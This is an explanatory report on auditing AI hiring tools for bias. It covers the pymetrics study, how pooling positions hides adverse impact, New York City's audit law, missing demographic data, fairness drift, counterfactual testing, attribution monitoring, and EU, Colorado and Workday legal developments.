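Hopes for explanations remain high. Supporters argue that explanations let people recognize bias against protected groups, trace a fairness gap to particular inputs, and challenge decisions about themselves. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that addressed explainability also addressed fairness.

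In their critical survey, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues asked for such claims to be more specific. "Explanations improve fairness" could mean that people notice a sensitive input, that error rates become more equal, or that reviewers catch more mistakes. In the biography experiment, which Schoeffer also led, highlighting gendered words had the first two effects but did not help reviewers catch more mistakes.

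The experiments are strong evidence against relying on explanations to make case-by-case review fair, but much weaker evidence about audits. Participants were mostly crowd workers who saw one person at a time, which Goyal and colleagues acknowledge made it hard to compare applicants. An analyst who has already measured an approval gap has the whole dataset and time to check for proxies, and can use attributions to find the inputs behind the gap. An experiment with professional auditors could test whether they do this well.

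The argument that explanations help people challenge decisions is also partly convincing. Pi notes that many scholars consider an explanation necessary for a meaningful appeal, although critics object that this puts the burden on the person the decision has harmed. Someone refused a loan can use an explanation to correct a wrong income figure, but not to show that the lender treats women worse. Some groups may also benefit less if they find explanations harder to understand or act on. According to Popoola and Sheppard, no existing fairness measure captures that difference.

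## Monitoring hiring tools after deployment

An employer that keeps a hiring tool's decisions on file can compare outcomes across groups, which a reviewer who sees one applicant at a time cannot do. The result depends on how the employer sorts the decisions. In the first large study of hiring tools in real use, one vendor's tools passed a standard bias check when researchers pooled all the decisions, but many failed when the researchers checked each job separately.

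### One vendor's tools in 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. The paper counts these as rejections because the average position drew 2,404 applications, more than recruiters could have read.

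They applied the test that US employment regulators use, which starts from the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

A position has adverse impact on a group if the ratio is below 0.8 (the 80% rule) and the gap is too large to put down to chance. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so the vendor passes. Researchers from pymetrics had reached the same result earlier. The picture changes when each position counts separately:

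| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had used the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The figures in the third row are shares of applications, although the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describes them as shares of applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.7%.

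The games contain no names or other obvious demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers do not yet know why the disparities arose. The disparities also do not prove illegal discrimination. The researchers had no measure of how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, and they could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

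They found that 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation at all, a pattern no single employer could see. If four employers each rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, only about 3% of applicants would be rejected by all four. This simple estimate ignores differences between positions, but the researchers' more careful baseline was also well below the observed rate. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, rejections were close to what independent decisions would produce.

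### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose that a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and that each job attracts 100 people from each of two groups:

| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40% | 20% | 0.5, against group B |
| Finance | 20% | 40% | 0.5, against group A |
| **Both** | **30%** | **30%** | **1** |

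The vendor's overall ratio is perfect even though each job fails the 80% rule badly. In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, called a similar example "roughly the pattern we found."

The published figures suggest that dilution also played a large part. Only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so strong reversals against that group were rare. Even without any reversal, a large gap in a few positions can be hidden when they are pooled with many others. If one position recommends 60% of White and 42% of Black applicants, and nine others of equal size recommend 60% and 57%, the first has a ratio of 0.70 but the ten together have a ratio of 0.93.

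Grouping positions by broad occupation did not help much. Only the architecture and engineering group had an overall ratio below 0.8 for Black or Asian applicants.

### New York City's audit rule

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, under Local Law 144. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. Under *Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The rules define the impact ratio as the Stanford study does, but the city sets no pass mark.

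The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law does not require any specific action after a bad audit result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The guidance also lets an auditor pool data from several employers, even if they used the tool for different types of jobs. An auditor could therefore have pooled all of pymetrics' positions and reported no ratio below 0.8 for the four largest racial groups.

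*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected the 116 audits the researchers could find from the law's first 16 months. These included audits from only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify which job the employer used the tool for. The law allows auditors to use test data when real data are scarce, and some audits used scores from a random number generator, which provide no information about the tool. Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

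Some of those low ratios may be due to chance in small groups. In the city's example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 White men, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of the women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave such small groups out of the ratios, which avoids false alarms but means nobody checks how the tool treats them.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and found it "ineffective," citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

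An employer that wants to know how its tool treats people therefore has to do more than the audit. The steps below are in the order it would need to take them.

### Choosing the groups

The New York rule covers sex and race but not age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that links these gaps to industry lobbying. An employer can add age bands to its own checks, since US law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination.

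*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes socio-economic status as the least audited characteristic in research on language models. It may also be one of the most important. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six models to advise on 900 invented school students, changing only a label such as "low-income" or "Hispanic male." When the prompt gave little besides the label, the models rated low-income students' prospects 0.59 points lower on a four-point scale than an unlabeled student's, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher. Across all the questions with minimal information, the average effect was 0.31 points for socio-economic labels and 0.15 for racial ones.

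These were school decisions, and the prompts stated the student's background outright, which job applications rarely do. An employer could instead ask applicants an optional question about their parents' education or occupation and withhold the answers from the tool and the recruiters.

Combinations of demographic characteristics matter too, as the Rotterdam profiles showed, but each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, seven racial categories and three age bands make 42 groups, many of them too small to analyze within a single role.

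### Finding out who belongs to each group

Many applicants do not state their race, and some employers never ask. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Race or sex data was missing for some applicants in 83% of the New York audits, and for most applicants in several of them.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could change a result. If x applicants have no recorded group, and all of them in fact belong to the group in question, then

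selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black, the highest group's selection rate was 55%, and another 20 applicants gave no race. The reported ratio between the two groups' rates would be 0.91. If all 20 were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 42% to 58%, depending on how many of the 20 the tool selected, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.76 to 1.06. Of the published ratios for which the researchers could do this calculation, 70% could have been below 0.8.

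That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are very unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

An employer can also estimate race from names and addresses. New York does not accept estimates in its official audits, and they can make a biased tool look fair. Suppose that a tool selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.60. The groups are the same size, and the estimates put 70% of people in the right one. The measured rates are then

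estimated group A: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%

estimated group B: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 36%

The measured ratio is 0.82, so the tool passes. An analyst who knows the error rate can correct for the errors, but only if they are unrelated to the tool's decisions. This condition fails if, for example, the tool favors Black applicants whose names are typical of White people, because the estimates would count those applicants as White.

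It is therefore better to ask applicants directly and tell them clearly that recruiters will not see their answers. The employer should also compare selection rates for applicants who answered and those who did not. A large difference would suggest that the ratios are based on an unusual subset of applicants.

### Tracking decisions and errors by role

Once the groups are defined, the employer can calculate each group's selection rate for each role at every stage where the tool removes applicants. If the tool only ranks applicants, the employer needs to calculate the rates at the point in the ranking where recruiters stop reading.

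Errors are harder to track than decisions because an employer does not normally learn how rejected applicants would have performed. The hiring equivalent of the wrongful flag rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects. An employer can estimate it by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants without telling the interviewers what the tool recommended. This takes time, and interviewers have biases of their own, but the employer cannot get this rate from records of the people it hired.

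Small samples make the comparison treacherous. Say that the tool wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants in one group and 14% in another. The usual test, which Bommasani and colleagues applied to selection rates, is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people, and p the rate for both groups together, here 12%. Chance alone produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time.

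| Suitable applicants per group | z | Chance of a gap this large if the groups are treated equally | 95% range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.2 | 22% | −2.4 to 10.4 points |
| 2,000 | 3.9 | 0.01% | 2.0 to 6.0 points |

With 200 people per group, the data fit a gap of 8 points as well as they fit equal treatment. A test of this size will detect a true gap of 4 points less than a quarter of the time. About 1,000 people per group would raise the chance to 80%. "No significant difference" in a small sample is therefore not evidence that a tool is fair, and the employer should publish the range of gaps consistent with the data along with the rate.

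An employer can build larger samples by combining several months of applications for the same role, but combining different roles would bring back the problem of pooling.

Testing many roles creates the opposite problem, false alarms. The Stanford researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction because it limits the expected share of false findings instead of the chance of even one. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m tests with 5% × k/m. In 100 tests, it compares the tenth-smallest p-value with 0.005, while Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.0005. The correction reduced the number of positions found to have adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, out of 772 with enough data. The researchers point out that a regulator might investigate any of the 136.

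### Fairness can change while the model stays the same

A good result on one bias audit does not stay valid indefinitely. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that organizations typically audit a model at launch and rarely monitor it afterward, and that two popular fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, each report on a single point in time.

A change in the applicants is enough to upset a fairness measure. Suppose that a tool recommends 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones in both groups, and that half of each group is suitable. It then recommends 50% of each. The next year, after the employer starts advertising more widely, only 30% of the applicants from group B are suitable:

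0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%

The impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.76, although the model and both its error rates are unchanged. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves the general result. If the distribution of the model's inputs stays the same for suitable applicants in each group, and for unsuitable ones, equal error rates remain equal when the proportion of suitable applicants changes, but statistical parity may not hold. An employer that tracks both error rates and statistical parity can tell this kind of change from one in which the tool has started making more mistakes about one group.

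Property tax offers unusually clear evidence of such drift. Officials in Cook County, Illinois, estimate what each home is worth, and the owner's tax depends on the estimate. They have long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, which is a socio-economic bias. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, compared the estimates with sale prices. In the county's southern suburbs in 2017, the official value of a typical home was a 27% smaller share of its sale price than that of a home half as expensive. The officials then left the values alone until 2020, while prices rose fastest in the cheapest neighborhoods. By the end of that period the difference was 23%. (The percentages follow from the slopes that Liu reports, −0.46 and −0.38.)

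The county later introduced a machine learning model, one area at a time. In Chicago in 2021, it removed about half of the bias. In the southern suburbs in 2023, it had no detectable effect, partly because prices stopped rising in the neighborhoods where the model had learned to predict high values. An auditor who looked at only one place would have credited or blamed the model for effects of the housing market. The Chicago result is somewhat uncertain, with a p-value of 0.03 or 0.08 depending on the analysis.

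A hiring tool scores each new applicant, so it does not have this problem of frozen values. But it learns from data on past employees, and the labor market changes. Liu recommends timing audits by changes in the market rather than by the calendar. An employer following this advice would run an extra check whenever it recruits in a new region, changes its advertising or sees a jump in applications.

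Drift can also be small. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the racial gap in a credit model's approval rates stayed between about 1 and 3 percentage points each year. Among people who would repay, the gap varied more, from 1 to 8 points. Both gaps changed most in 2020 and 2021, when the researchers simulated a recession.

### Repeating counterfactual tests

When the pattern of an employer's real hiring decisions changes, the cause may be the tool or the applicants. A fixed set of test cases can separate the two. If the employer runs the same 500 pairs of résumés every month, with each pair differing only in the name, any lasting change in the results must come from the tool. The employer should also run the set whenever the vendor updates the model or a recruiter rewrites the prompt, because adding details about a company to the prompt was enough to bring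 out racial gaps in the résumé experiments.

The test cases need to resemble real applications. Adamczyk and colleagues found that the average effect of a demographic label was 0.19 points when they described students vaguely and 0.07 when they supplied grades and attendance. A test with bare descriptions would exaggerate the bias in a tool that normally receives full résumés, but might measure it about right in one that receives only a short summary.

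If the tool chooses between options, tests also need to vary their order. If a model always picks the first of two candidates, a test that always lists the woman first would find a complete bias in favor of women. Mozo Quesada and colleagues ran 1.6 million decisions on models that return a choice and a probability instead of text, which some companies already use to score job candidates. Swapping two options changed between 0% and 73% of the choices, depending on the model. They recommend running every case in both orders and checking the probabilities as well as the choices. One commercial model looked unbiased because it answered "unknown" to 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, but among the other answers, it still tended to give stereotypical ones higher probabilities.

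Some hiring tools use data with few details that an employer could change to test for bias. For example, an applicant's results in the pymetrics games include no name or pronoun, so an employer would have to compare real groups of applicants.

### Comparing attributions over time

A change in the distribution of feature attributions is another possible warning sign, and several researchers have proposed monitoring for it. An employer can calculate attributions as soon as the tool scores someone, long before anyone knows whether the decision was right. Mougan's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), develops a method that trains a second model to distinguish old attributions from new ones. If the second model does better than chance, the attributions have shifted.

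Attributions can catch changes that the scores conceal and ignore changes that do not matter to the model. Take a tool that scores applicants as a + b and ignores a third input, c:

| Average | Last year | This year | Change in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| b | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| c (ignored) | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| **Score** | **10** | **10** | |

A monitor of the average score detects no change. A monitor of the inputs reacts most strongly to c, which has no effect on anyone. A monitor of the attributions flags a and b. If b is years of continuous employment, which career breaks reduce, the shift would give the employer a reason to compare the tool's decisions about men and women.

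But attributions describe how the model reached a score, not whether the score was right. If experience in a particular software package stops predicting good work, the tool will keep giving it the same weight, and the attributions will stay the same while the errors grow.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that attributions can also miss harm that comes from changed inputs. They trained models on data such as the COMPAS records, then disturbed the inputs with random noise and compared the most important inputs before and after. One of their measures is the overlap between the two lists:

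overlap = inputs on both lists / inputs on either list

If two lists of five share four inputs, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. SHAP's lists could stay stable even when wrongful flag rates rose sharply for protected groups. Monitoring inputs one at a time was also unreliable, because it missed a subtle disturbance to age in the COMPAS data that raised the wrongful flag rate.

The noise was artificial, and for some tests the researchers made it strong enough to damage the models. They also averaged each input's importance over everyone, which could hide a change within one group. Splitting the importance scores by group, as in the lending analyses, would be an improvement. Zafar and colleagues instead combine four checks and call for an audit if any one raises an alarm. This catches more problems than any single check, but it must also produce more false alarms.

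It remains an open question whether attributions reveal unfairness sooner than inputs or outputs do. According to *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026), Mougan and colleagues state that detecting a shift in attributions does not predict a loss of performance, and earlier work on tabular data never tested whether the alarm comes before the failure. Employers can check for unfairness more simply and directly by comparing selection rates across groups. Attributions are more useful for finding which input is behind a gap once it has appeared.

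### Setting triggers and naming who acts

Monitoring achieves nothing if nobody has to respond. Rotterdam had a script that could have exposed some of its model's disparities, and never ran it. An employer should therefore write down in advance what result calls for action, who must take it and by when. An invented plan might look like this:

| Result | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio below 0.8 in a role, and statistically significant | Head of recruitment | Stop automatic rejections in that role within two days |
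| Impact ratio below 0.8, but too few people to be sure | Data analyst | Add earlier months and interview a random sample of rejected applicants |
| Gap of more than 2 points in the monthly counterfactual test | Manager of the vendor contract | Ask the vendor what changed, and return to the previous version |
| More than 30% of applicants without group data | Human resources manager | Review how the form asks for it |
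| Shift in attributions | Data analyst | Compare decisions by group, without suspending the tool |

The exact numbers are a matter of judgment. A low threshold makes recruiters ignore the alarms, and requiring certainty, the standard that ended Amsterdam's pilot, would rule out every tool. It matters more that the person named has the authority to switch the tool off and that the contract requires the vendor to provide each applicant's scores.

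Legal responsibility is less clearly divided between the employer and the vendor. Bana told Dunham that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor," and New York also makes the employer responsible for obtaining an audit. But the employer may see only its own applicants, while the vendor can compare hundreds of positions.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats tools that select job applicants as high-risk. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Act divides duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, here the employer. The provider must manage risks and data quality, keep logs, make human oversight possible and correct a system that breaks the rules. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool and ensure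 any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If the employer identifies a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend the tool.

The provider also needs a plan to collect performance data throughout the system's life. As Liu points out, the Act does not specify what result should trigger a review, and it requires a new formal assessment only after a substantial change to the system itself. A change in the applicants would not count as one, even if it lowered an impact ratio from 1 to 0.76.

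Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them, and one draft, prEN 18283, deals with managing bias in AI systems. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as hiring, until December 2027 at the latest, because the standards were not ready. Bommasani and colleagues still gave the original date in May 2026.

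Colorado has moved further from regular checks. Its 2024 law required an assessment when an organization started using a high-risk system, every year after, and within 90 days of a substantial change. In May 2026, the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the assessments, according to Liu, and relies on notices, explanations of unfavorable decisions and human review.

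### The case against Workday

In the United States, a lawsuit may do more than either kind of statute to settle what duties vendors have to applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He claims that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In May 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide.

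The judge has also ruled that federal discrimination law can apply to Workday as it does to an employer, because the company does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. In June 2026, according to Dunham, the judge was considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law.

New York's audits do not cover age, so they would provide little evidence about the central claim. To test it, the two sides would need selection rates by age band for each position from the company, but its clients may never have recorded their applicants' ages.
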